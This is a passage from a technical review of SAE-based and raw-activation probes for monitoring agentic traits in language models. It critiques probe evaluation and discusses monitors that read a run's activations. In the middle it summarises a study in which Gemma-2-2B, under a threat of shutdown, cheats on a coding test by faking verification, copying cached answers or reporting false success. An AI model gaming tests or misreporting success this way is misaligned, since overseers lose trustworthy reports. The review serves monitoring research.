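A linear probe with weights w on the SAE's pre-activations is equivalent to a linear probe on the raw activation with weights W_encᵀw, a vector of 2,048 numbers. If W_enc has full rank, every raw probe also has an equivalent on the pre-activations. The two fitted probes can still differ, because the penalty applies to different weights. But only ReLU and TopK can increase or reduce what a linear probe can express.

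The ReLU in an SAE encoder can let a linear probe on latents detect patterns that a linear probe on raw activations cannot. For example, if one latent is ReLU(x₁) and another is ReLU(−x₁), a probe that adds them computes |x₁|, which is high at both extremes of x₁. No linear probe on x₁ can do that. A small neural network on the raw activations could learn the same pattern, so a fair comparison should include nonlinear raw probes.

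### What TopK discards

TopK makes the value of each latent depend on all the others. Suppose k is 64 and the latent for asking permission has a pre-activation of 0.5 on two prompts. On a short chat message, 40 other latents exceed 0.5, so the latent keeps its value. On a prompt full of code, 90 others exceed 0.5, so TopK sets it to zero. The probe then can't use the evidence about permission in the code prompt, even though it is as strong as in the chat message.

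A weak signal is therefore most likely to disappear when the text contains a lot of other content, as an agent's context usually does. TopK discards over 99% of the 16,384 pre-activations but a smaller share of the information, because the encoder computes them all from 2,048 numbers, which makes them largely redundant.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, measured the effect on a version of GPT-4o. Their SAE had about 512,000 latents, with 64 active per token. For each task, they kept the roughly 1,000 latents or pre-activations that differed most between the classes. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a probe on the last token's pre-activations did about as well as a probe on raw activations, as expected from the algebra.

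For their probes on latents, they replaced TopK with a fixed threshold that leaves 64 latents active on average. Each latent then depends only on its own pre-activation, which removes the competition in the permission example. Anyone with a trained TopK SAE can make this change without retraining it, but the threshold still sets weak signals to zero.

### 113 datasets and strong baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE latents improve probes on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on each text, recorded the last token's activation at layer 20, and trained probes on the activations and, separately, on their SAE latents. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

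For the SAE probes, they kept the k latents whose averages differed most between the classes, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict the probability of a class. They used k = 16 for probes that a person can read and k = 128 for accuracy. They compared these with probes on raw activations that used logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

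Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and uses it on new data. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. Comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline would instead have favoured the SAE, because the best of many attempts is partly lucky. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and the best raw probe scores 0.90, but on the test data they score 0.88 and 0.89. The practitioner picks the SAE probe and gets a test AUROC 0.01 lower than if SAE probes had not been an option.

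This procedure needs validation data that resembles the test data. When the labels are noisy or the type of text shifts, the two don't match, so for those conditions they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression.

| Condition | What varied | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Picked on 14 of 113 datasets; slightly lower average AUROC |
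| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Another language, altered names or harder versions of a task (8 datasets) | Often worse than logistic regression |

Latents gave no average gain at any sample size, even when data was scarce, where they should have helped most. The procedure picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets in some conditions, so the lack of gain was not because it ignored them. Using layer 20 may have slightly favoured the raw probes, because they did best there.

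The results under distribution shift are easier to explain. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English but omitted this limitation. Kantamneni and colleagues also removed latents that a language model judged irrelevant, but on the tasks where this helped, it recovered only a small part of the lost performance.

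They found that the number of latents in the SAE made little difference, while SAEs with more active latents per token gave better probes. This suggests that Yap's setting of 64 active latents in the middle layers may be low for detection, even though it makes the SAE's representation easier to interpret. Across eight newer SAE designs, the improvement in probing was not statistically significant.

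### Gains from pooling

These results seem to contradict a 2024 study by Bricken and colleagues, who reported that probes on latents did slightly better than probes on raw activations. They used every token of the text instead of only the last, taking each latent's highest value across all tokens (max-pooling). If a latent for threats has the values 0, 0, 3 and 0 on four tokens, its pooled value is 3, so a brief threat still affects the pooled value however long the text is.

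They max-pooled the raw activations for their baseline in the same way. But the highest value of a single residual-stream coordinate reveals little about the text, so the baseline was weak. Kantamneni and colleagues replaced it with an attention-pooled probe, which learns two directions q and v:

score = Σₜ softmax(xₜ · q) (xₜ · v)

The sum runs over the tokens. The softmax turns the dot products with q into positive weights that add up to 1, so q determines how much each token counts and v determines what the probe measures at each token.

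Last-token SAE probes beat the raw baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the latents were max-pooled, then fell to 8.7% when the raw baselines could also pool across tokens, using attention. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60 for this experiment, so the changes may reflect only a few datasets. Still, most of the gain from max-pooling seems to have come from using more tokens rather than from the SAE latents.

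Tillman and Mossing were more favourable to SAEs. They tested probes for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and sentiment. Max-pooling substantially improved the probes on latents but worsened those on raw activations. They concluded that SAE-based probes outperform raw ones when the monitor can't use extra computation for each text. After pooling, they found no noticeable difference between latents and pre-activations, perhaps because a latent that falls below the threshold at one token can exceed it at another.

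However, their raw probes used only the last token or simple pooling, without the attention pooling that had removed much of the advantage elsewhere. Their max-pooled probes also generalised worse than last-token raw probes in two of four tests, most clearly when trained on English and tested on other languages. This result and the living room latent suggest that latents can be tied to a particular language even when their descriptions are not.

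Pooling usually helped, but on sentiment, max-pooled latents did worse than last-token probes when there were few training examples. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token already summarises the reviewer's opinion, so the other tokens mostly add noise.

An agent's disposition may be more like sentiment than like a threat, because a threat appears in a particular part of the text, while a disposition concerns what the agent will do next. Max-pooling over Yap's prompts could also make the wording problem worse, because the pooled code would keep the peak activations from a single stock phrase in a HIGH prompt. The last token is a sensible starting point for predictions made just before an action, though monitoring a whole run raises further questions about pooling.

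Tillman and Mossing appended a question to each text, such as whether it contains violence, and trained a raw probe on the last token of the extended prompt. This probe needed less training data than either SAE probes or ordinary raw probes, and it generalised at least as well as the ordinary raw probe in all four tests. However, the method requires extra computation for every text.

### A test with known features

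Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so a weak latent could reflect a bad SAE or a concept that isn't a single direction. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removed this ambiguity by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature has its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, and each activation is the sum of the directions of the features active in that sample. Some features tend to occur together, and many can occur only when a broader one is present, as a "golden retriever" feature would occur only with a "dog" feature.

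They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on these activations, deliberately fewer than the true features. They then matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and checked whether the two were active on the same samples. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

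The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the activations, trained separately for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968.

The two scores were obtained under different conditions. The logistic probes were trained on labels, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a threshold for each one. The SAE learned its latents without labels, and each latent was scored alone, counting as a detection whenever it was above zero. A trait probe on SAE latents would also be trained on labels and could combine many latents, so the gap could be smaller. The experiment shows that a single latent is an unreliable detector even if the SAE's assumptions hold, but not how well a trained probe on all the latents would do.

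The synthetic data also suits linear probes, because every feature is a linear direction by construction. Autonomy may or may not be a linear direction in a real model, and no synthetic benchmark can settle this. The size of the gap also cannot be extrapolated to a language model, because nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap.

When the researchers made the benchmark's features more strongly correlated, most SAEs reconstructed the activations better, but their latents matched the true features slightly less well. Earlier work suggests that SAEs save capacity by mixing correlated features into one latent. If a model tends to use tools in the same situations where it acts without asking, an SAE might merge the two traits into one latent, and a probe for either would then also detect the other.

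The SAE design with the most accurate reconstructions had poor latents, so low reconstruction error alone is not enough reason to choose one SAE over another for probing.

### A few positive examples

Serious misbehaviour by agents is likely to be rare, so a monitor may have to be trained on thousands of harmless runs and only a handful of harmful ones. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the amount of data and the class balance separately, which doesn't quite cover this case. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied it in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

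Their SAE probes used the 1,024 latents with the largest difference between class averages. They note that this rule can select a latent with large values over one that separates the classes better, because latents have different scales. They report that Kantamneni and colleagues found that correcting for scale helps only when the probe uses fewer than 32 latents.

With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on all available negatives worked better on average than discarding most of them to balance the classes. For the five best probes, it raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam (with 1,750 negatives) and by 0.055 on honesty (with 340). With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost vanished. The study covered 13 kinds of probe, so these averages are not specific to SAE probes.

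The clearest result for SAE probes is that they kept improving as Tyagi and Heimersheim added synthetic spam emails, even at ten or twenty times the number of real ones. A language model wrote these emails based on the few real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked about as well as doubling the real examples, but adding ten or twenty times as many made performance worse. Raw linear probes gained moderately and then levelled off, and a probe that compares each activation with the two class averages became much worse.

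This favours latents if real examples are extremely scarce. But continued improvement from synthetic emails doesn't mean that SAE probes end up more accurate than raw ones, and spam is an easy concept for a modern model. Some of the generated emails were also nearly alike. Synthetic examples of an agent hiding a mistake would be harder to check, and probes trained on them could again learn the wording.

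Tyagi and Heimersheim also compared two SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. The one with about 16,000 latents, 408 of them active per token, gave better probes than the one with about 262,000 latents, 259 of them active. This agrees with the earlier finding that the number of active latents matters more than the total number.

### Massive activations

Language models often have a few activation coordinates with very large values at a few tokens, especially the first. These massive activations can make nearly all the variance in the residual stream lie along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) showed that this makes SAEs appear more accurate than they are.

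In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance, leaving 0.112% for all other components. Delisle and Tan's SAEs failed to explain only 0.037% of the total variance, but nearly all of that error was outside PC1. The reconstruction therefore lost about a third (0.037/0.112) of the variance that could distinguish one ordinary text from another.

PC1 also uses up active latents. TopK limits the number of active latents but not their magnitudes, so the SAE can reconstruct PC1 from many partly aligned latents whose other components cancel. On ordinary tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B, about 27 of the 64 active latents were partly aligned with PC1, leaving 37 for the rest of the content. In GPT-2 the number was below 3, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

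Delisle and Tan also trained probes on four text classification tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for four of their eight models. Random guessing would give about 35%.

| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Raw activation | 20 latents, last token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 63.5 |
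| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 69.1 |

Except in the last column, the probes used averages over up to 64 tokens. Probes on raw activations beat probes on 100 latents in all eight models, by 1.0 to 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy was still rising between 20 and 100 latents, so a probe on all latents might close some of the gap. The SAEs were also small and trained on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, whereas Yap used 200 million tokens of chat and tool use.

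Delisle and Tan then removed PC1 from the activations before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 from 33% to 22%. But the average accuracy of probes with 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The recovered variance apparently contained little information that was useful for classification, or little that a probe could use with only 20 latents. Removing PC1 made almost no difference to probes on raw activations either.

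For trait probes, massive activations seem to matter more for interpretation than for accuracy. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In the five most affected models, on average 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. After they excluded latents partly aligned with PC1, at most 4% of the total, most of the top 50 had a match. They did not test whether the same filter makes rankings by probe weight more stable, but the filter is easy to try before interpreting a list of top latents.

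The filter doesn't make the SAE as a whole reproducible. With or without PC1, only 44% to 68% of all latents had a close match in another run. A description that depends on one latent may therefore partly reflect chance in training, even if the probe predicts well.

### When latents are worth using

If the only goal is an accurate detector, the evidence favours a probe on raw activations as the default. On the large set of datasets, SAE probes gave no average gain even with little data, and the results more favourable to them came from comparisons that left out the strongest raw baseline. An SAE probe is still worth trying when a suitable SAE already exists, because SAE probes outperform raw probes on some datasets. The two probes should then be compared on the same validation data, with access to the same tokens.

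The case for using SAE latents for inspection is stronger, though not entirely one-sided. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. By examining it, they discovered a flaw in the dataset, where AI texts more often ended with a full stop and human texts with a space. A trait probe trained on the last token of templated prompts could easily learn a similar shortcut.

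They could have found the flaw without an SAE, because the raw probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. This method takes more work than looking up a latent's description, and it produces a single ranked list of texts for the whole probe. Latents divide the prediction into parts, so an experimenter might notice that an autonomy probe depends partly on latents for permission and partly on latents for full stops.

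In another dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or not, a single latent exposed many wrong labels. Logistic regression on raw activations could also find such errors. But on the sentences that a majority of three language models judged to be mislabelled, the latent matched the corrected labels more often than a 128-latent probe did, and both did considerably better than the raw probe. The raw probe seems to have learned more of the labelling errors. Latents could therefore be useful for detecting agentic traits, where labels taken from prompts are often wrong about the behaviour, but this result comes from one dataset and one latent.

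The automatic descriptions of latents need checking. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description was about names of researchers and scientific authors. Deleting it as irrelevant would have damaged a good probe.

A reasonable approach is to train probes on both SAE latents and raw activations with the same labels, use the more accurate probe for detection, and use the latents to look for shortcuts in the data. If the SAE probe is nearly as accurate, it may be worth using alone because it is easier to read. This is most plausible when a few latents are enough, as in Tillman and Mossing's harassment task, where ten latents gave competitive results with the full training set.

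Yap ran no probe on raw activations, so the study doesn't show how much the SAE raised or lowered accuracy for agentic traits. The R² of 0.79 for tool-use eagerness might be higher or lower without the SAE. Yap also ran no mean-difference baseline, which would score each prompt by its position along the direction from the average LOW activation to the average HIGH one. If that method predicted the labels equally well, neither the SAE nor the fitted weights would be necessary for detection. Both baselines could use the last-token activations Yap had already recorded and the same held-out pairs.

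## Testing whether the probe detects the trait

Yap's held-out R² scores measure how well the probes recover the HIGH and LOW labels, not how well they predict behaviour. Even without those baselines, the scores look impressive, at 0.865 for autonomy, 0.795 for risk calibration, 0.792 for tool-use eagerness, 0.737 for deference and 0.561 for persistence.

### From R² to AUROC

Most other probe studies report AUROC. Converting R² to AUROC requires an assumption about the scores. Suppose half the prompts are HIGH and half LOW, and the probe's scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation in both classes. Let d′ be the distance between the class means, measured in those standard deviations. The variance within each class is then 1. The class means lie d′/2 above and below the overall mean, which adds d′²/4 to the total variance. The squared correlation between scores and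 labels is the share of the variance that lies between the classes:

R² = (d′²/4) / (1 + d′²/4) = d′² / (d′² + 4)

Solving for d′ gives d′ = 2√(R²/(1 − R²)). The AUROC is the probability that a random HIGH score exceeds a random LOW score. The difference between the two scores has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An R² of 0.795 gives a d′ of 3.94 and an AUROC of Φ(2.79), or 0.997.

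| Trait | Held-out R² | Implied d′ | Implied AUROC | Implied accuracy at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.865 | 5.06 | 0.9998 | 99% |
| Risk calibration | 0.795 | 3.94 | 0.997 | 98% |
| Tool-use eagerness | 0.792 | 3.90 | 0.997 | 97% |
| Deference | 0.737 | 3.35 | 0.991 | 95% |
| Persistence | 0.561 | 2.26 | 0.945 | 87% |

By the same formula, an AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to an R² of only 0.35, so even the persistence probe, the weakest of the five, would count as a strong detector in most studies.

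The true AUROCs could be higher than in the table, because badly scaled scores lower R² without changing the ranking. They could also be lower if a probe works on some prompts and not on others. For example, a probe that predicts the label perfectly on 56% of the prompts and outputs 0.5 on the rest has an R² of 0.56 but an AUROC of 0.90. Yap gives one R² per trait, so the persistence probe might be fairly good on every template, or excellent on about half and useless on the rest.

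### Why the scores are so high

A probe for actual behaviour could hardly reach such scores, because an agent's behaviour is partly random. Suppose a model acts without asking in 90% of runs on half the scenarios and 10% on the other half. Even a probe that output exactly these probabilities would have an R² of only 0.64 on single runs, because its mean squared error would be 0.09 and the variance of the labels is 0.25. Four of Yap's five probes score higher than that.

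Yap's labels have no such randomness, since the text of the prompt determines each one. The main set also has only ten templates per trait, so the held-out prompts may closely resemble the training prompts. The probe would therefore probably score high whether it detects the trait, the meaning of the instruction or a few stock phrases, and further tests are needed to tell which.

### Holding out whole templates

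Yap describes the R² for risk calibration as a result on held-out contrastive pairs. This suggests that both prompts of a pair were on the same side of the split, but the paper doesn't specify whether all pairs from one template were also kept together. In the main set, each template yields 16 pairs per trait. If Yap held out a fifth of the pairs at random, about 13 of the 16 would be in the training data, and the probe would have been trained on similar prompts to nearly every test prompt.

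A grouped split keeps all 16 pairs from a template together. The experimenter fits the probe to nine templates, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this with each template held out in turn. If R² stays high, the probe doesn't depend on phrases that occur in only one template. Splitting by domain works the same way. A probe fitted to coding, research and communication prompts and tested on data analysis can't rely on cues specific to data analysis.

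Splitting the pairs by Yap's sub-behaviours would be even more informative. An experimenter could fit the autonomy probe to pairs for decision independence and action initiation, then test it on pairs for permission avoidance. A large drop in R² would suggest that the probe had learned separate instructions rather than a general trait.

None of these splits can reveal whether the probe relies on a cue that all the groups share. If every HIGH prompt contains the words "on your own", leaving out a template doesn't remove them from the training data. Ten templates also give only ten results to average. If R² had a standard deviation of 0.2 across held-out templates, the average would have a standard error of about 0.06.

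### A cheating detector that recognised the condition

In *Emotion steering moves cheat*, an independent study posted on LessWrong, a probe looked excellent or useless depending on how the data was split. The post carries an automated rejection notice under the forum's rule against text written by language models. Its measurements are also noisy, so it deserves more caution than most sources, but it includes the test that Yap's paper lacks.

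The author gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a coding test that it could not pass honestly. According to the prompt, seven attempts had already failed and another failure would lead to shutdown. The model could also take a forbidden shortcut, which varied by scenario: setting an environment variable that falsely marks the solution as verified, copying the answer from a cached file, or reporting success to a verification server.

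The author also steered the model with vectors for calmness and confidence. In the environment-variable scenario, the model cheated in 26% of runs without steering, in 44% when steered towards calm and confidence, and in 4% when steered away from them. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged which runs counted as cheating.

The three scenarios and several steering settings made up 17 conditions. The author trained logistic regression probes to predict whether the model would cheat, using the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. The AUROCs below cover seven layers.

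| Data held out for testing | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the runs | 0.80–0.90 |
| One of three batches of runs | 0.71–0.82 |
| One whole condition | 0.49–0.52 |

Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 56% across the conditions. With a random split, a probe can identify a run's condition and predict that condition's usual rate. A probe that did only this would have an AUROC of about 0.75, given the published rates and 50 runs per condition. Identifying the condition could explain much of the probe's apparent success, though perhaps not all of it.

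The split by batch was stricter than the random split but still gave a misleadingly good result. A split by template could have the same problem if some of Yap's templates were paraphrases of each other.

The study concludes that the activations before generation do not encode the decision to cheat in a way that transfers between conditions, and that the decision emerges as the model writes. The probe results are consistent with the first claim but do not establish the second. There were only seventeen conditions to learn from, and steering towards calm and confidence had opposite effects in two scenarios, raising cheating from 26% to 44% with the environment variable but reducing it from 46% to 8% with the cached file. Such reversals could make a probe fail on a new condition even if the activations contained some usable information.

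The author also tried to reduce cheating by subtracting probe directions from every token's activation at layer 20. The directions came from different probes, trained on activations recorded during the responses rather than at the end of the prompt. The table gives the cheating rates, as judged by two language models, before and after subtracting the direction that predicted cheating.

| Condition | Judged by Sonnet 4.6 | Judged by Opus 4.7 |
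|---|---|---|
| Environment variable, no emotion steering | 80% → 70% | 33% → 33% |
| Environment variable, steered towards calm and confidence | 53% → 57% | 57% → 27% |
| Cached file, steered towards calm and confidence | 20% → 27% | 38% → 40% |

On average, the cheating rate did not change according to Sonnet and fell by 9 percentage points according to Opus. Subtracting another direction, trained on how the model framed the task, had no consistent effect on cheating either. With 30 to 50 runs per condition, each change has a margin of error of about 20 to 25 points, so the results are evidence against a large, consistent reduction but not against a moderate one.

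Disagreement between the two judges adds to the uncertainty. For the same unsteered runs, one judge found a cheating rate of 80% and the other 33%. On a separate sample, their agreement on cheating was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on labels from one judge may learn that judge's standards as well as the model's behaviour.

Steering the same model did work with a different vector, derived from stories about AI agents acting with and without authorisation. In the largest case, the cheating rate rose from 20% with the vector subtracted to 72% with it added, as judged by Sonnet alone. General resistance to steering in Gemma-2-2B therefore doesn't explain why the probe direction failed.

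A test with a single SAE latent linked to cheating was harder to interpret. Removing the latent and strengthening it each raised cheating by about 25 points. If the latent specifically controlled cheating, the two changes should have had opposite effects, so both may have disrupted the model's reasoning instead.

### Selection, random labels and word counts

Even with a good split, scores can be inflated if the experimenter uses the test data to choose settings. Yap chose the ridge penalty λ by held-out R² and describes no separate test set, so the reported value is probably the best of four penalties' results on the same pairs. If all four penalties had a true R² of 0.50 and their measured values had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best result would average 0.55. The real bias is probably smaller, because four fits to the same data have similar errors.

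Yap may also have used the test data to choose the SAE. The choice was based on the Trait Association Score, which depends on the labels, and Yap doesn't say whether the calculation excluded the held-out pairs.

Nested cross-validation avoids both problems. The experimenter holds out one template, uses the other nine to choose the SAE and λ, refits the probe on those nine, and scores it once on the held-out template. The experimenter then repeats the whole procedure for each of the other templates.

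The experimenter can check the procedure by running it with random labels. If the average R² on held-out data is positive, there is a leak between training and test data or a bias from selection.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more demanding version in 2019, called a control task. They gave every word type a random label and trained a probe to predict it from the word's representation. The labels had no linguistic meaning, so the probe had to memorise which word had which label. Selectivity is the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the real result.

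For a trait probe, the experimenter could toss a coin for each template and, on tails, swap HIGH and LOW for all 16 of its pairs. The new labels no longer describe a trait but remain consistent within each template. If a probe can predict them on held-out pairs from the same templates, it can memorise templates, so a high R² on a random split is weak evidence for anything more general. With 16,384 weights and ten templates, a ridge probe could probably do this. Yap reports no control task of either kind.

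A text-only baseline tests whether the probe needs the activations. The experimenter counts how often each word appears in each prompt and fits the same regression to the counts, using the same splits. On the evaluation-awareness prompts that Noël examined, word occurrences alone gave an AUROC as high as the one implied for Yap's deference probe. Yap's prompts might be harder to separate by vocabulary, but Yap's paper doesn't include this baseline.

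Well-designed prompt pairs can prevent a probe from relying on word counts. For example, "Don't ask me, just decide" and "Don't just decide, ask me" contain the same words but give opposite instructions. A probe that separates many such pairs, in wordings absent from its training data, must be using information about word order and probably about meaning. It could still be detecting what the user wants rather than what the agent will do.

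### Dependence on the SAE

Delisle and Tan found that many SAE latents have no close match in a second training run, so a probe fitted to another SAE might use quite different latents. The experimenter can train several SAEs on the same layer, refit the probe to each, and compare the predictions on held-out prompts. If the probes made similar predictions using different latents, this would support using the probe as a detector but would not support interpreting its individual weights.

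Yap trained one SAE per layer and reports no repeat runs. Training the nine SAEs took about 72 GPU-hours, and the whole study cost about $250 in rented computing. At the same rate, training two more SAEs for each of the four layers the probes use would take about 64 GPU-hours and cost roughly $200.

A latent that recurs in every run may still not activate on every text that fits its apparent meaning. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this by collecting 15 passages that activated a latent and having GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. The prompt contained the original passages rather than a description of the latent, so an inaccurate description could not affect the result.

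The method was applied to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with high automatic interpretability scores, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Someone who reads the passages that activate such a latent would see a clear concept, but not how often the latent fails to activate when that concept is present.

Tian and colleagues also checked whether the generated passages resembled the originals. Human raters who did not know where each passage came from judged 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate their latent to be indistinguishable from the latent's activating passages, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The low scores therefore seem to reflect gaps in the latents rather than poor generated text.

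One possible cause is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for mathematics may stay inactive on a text about algebra because a separate algebra latent activates instead. A general latent for asking permission could stay inactive on requests for permission to send an email because an email latent activates instead. If the training prompts contained no emails, ridge regression would give the email latent little or no weight, and the probe would miss these requests too.

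Using many latents partly protects a probe when individual latents fail to activate. If ten relevant latents each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and fail independently, at least eight of them are active on 93% of relevant texts. In practice the failures may coincide, because an unfamiliar wording or language can keep several latents from activating at once.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. Allowing more latents to be active per token raised sensitivity slightly. The higher sensitivity of smaller SAEs is mildly encouraging for Yap's, which have only 16,384 latents. However, Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often stopped responding when the passages were shortened to about 20 tokens. These filters removed 51–79% of latents, depending on SAE size. A latent for an agentic trait might well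 need a longer context, so the averages may overstate how sensitive such latents are.

### New scenarios and personas

An agent's context can include a system prompt, tool descriptions, file contents and error messages. A probe that works on new templates may still fail in such a context, so the test set should include complete agent scenarios, preferably written by someone who has not seen the training templates. The paper gives no probe scores on such scenarios, although Yap ran the unsteered model on 50 of them for the steering experiments.

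System prompts also often give the agent a role, which can affect the probe. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) compares trait vectors extracted from a model in its default assistant role with vectors extracted under prompted personas. The representation of a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they accompanied differences in how well probes worked and how steering affected behaviour. Probes trained on the default assistant may therefore work less well when the model takes on another persona, which is when a monitor may be most needed.

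A persona could raise or lower all of a probe's scores by the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact but make the old cut-off wrong. A few labelled examples from the new persona would be enough to correct the cut-off.

A change in the trait's direction is more serious. Suppose the trait lies along (1, 0) for the default assistant and along (0.6, 0.8) for a persona, with equal noise in all directions. A probe along (1, 0) measures only 60% of the separation for the persona. If d′ is 4 for the default assistant, it falls to 2.4 for the persona, and the AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.955. Recalibrating the cut-off can't recover this loss, so the experimenter has to retrain the probe on several personas and test it on one left out of training.

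What a probe detects may also depend on the layer it reads. Zhong (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, argues that late layers control whether a model expresses a refusal it computed earlier. If autonomy works similarly, Yap's five probes, which all read middle layers (between 15 and 23 of 40), could detect an inclination that the persona then prevents the model from acting on.

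Work on preferences is more encouraging. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. They found a direction that tracked changes in the model's preferences across a range of prompts and situations. Their labels were the model's own choices, so the probe had to predict what the model preferred rather than what a prompt told it to prefer. This may have helped the direction generalise, although choosing between two tasks is simpler than carrying out a task with tools.

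### The minimum evidence for a trait

To show that a probe detects autonomy, the experimenter should test whether it predicts the model's own behaviour in neutrally worded scenarios, even if the training labels come from contrastive prompts like Yap's. The experimenter should fix the SAE, the layer, λ and the cut-off before running the test.

Yap's 50 scenarios would allow a small first test if their wording is neutral. The outcome needs a careful definition, because the unsteered agent made no tool call in 38% of the scenarios, and Yap counts every run without a question to the user as autonomous, even if the agent did nothing. A better test would compare runs in which the agent acted with runs in which it asked the user a question, and treat the rest separately.

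Fifty scenarios are also too few to estimate the AUROC precisely. With 25 scenarios in which the agent acts and 25 in which it asks, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.89. With 200 of each, the interval narrows to about 0.70 to 0.80.

The probe also has to beat two simple alternatives on the same scenarios. One predicts the average rate of asking within each type of task, which guards against the mistake in the cheating study. The other is a text classifier trained on the same labels as the probe. If either does as well as the probe, the result doesn't show that the activations contain information about the agent beyond what is in its prompt.

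The test should also show that the probe is specific to the trait. An autonomy probe should be better than the probes for persistence or risk calibration at predicting whether the agent asks the user. Different weights don't establish this, because probes with perpendicular weight vectors can still give the same scores. This happens if one probe uses latent A, another uses latent B, and the two latents always rise together.

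The checks on prompts should come first because they take much less compute than running agents. If R² drops sharply on held-out templates, or word counts predict the labels equally well, there is little reason to run agents thousands of times. A probe that passes these checks detects what a prompt asks for across different wordings, but it may not detect a disposition. Yap's published R² values don't yet show that the probes generalize across wordings, because the values could come from random splits of ten templates.

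## Reading a probe during an agent's run

All of Yap's R² values come from single short prompts. An agent's run is much longer and contains text from several sources. The developer writes a system prompt, the user makes a request, and then the model writes reasoning and tool calls and the tools return web pages, files or error messages, often dozens of times. Anyone monitoring such a run has to decide which tokens to score with the probe, how to combine the scores, and what combined score should raise an alarm.

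Developers want monitors of this kind because a model's text is becoming a less reliable guide to its reasoning. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now works on such monitors. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning stays inside the network, a monitor that reads only the transcript will miss more of it.

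### Which token to read

During a run, a model alternates between prefill, when it processes new input such as the user's request or a tool result, and decode, when it generates its own text one token at a time. A probe can score every token in both phases, but a high score on input tokens may reflect the text rather than the agent. For example, an autonomy probe may score high on the sentence "never ask for permission" in a file the agent opens. The last token before the agent starts its reply is a safer place to read the probe, because it is the closest match to the position Yap used and its activation can reflect everything the agent has read so far.

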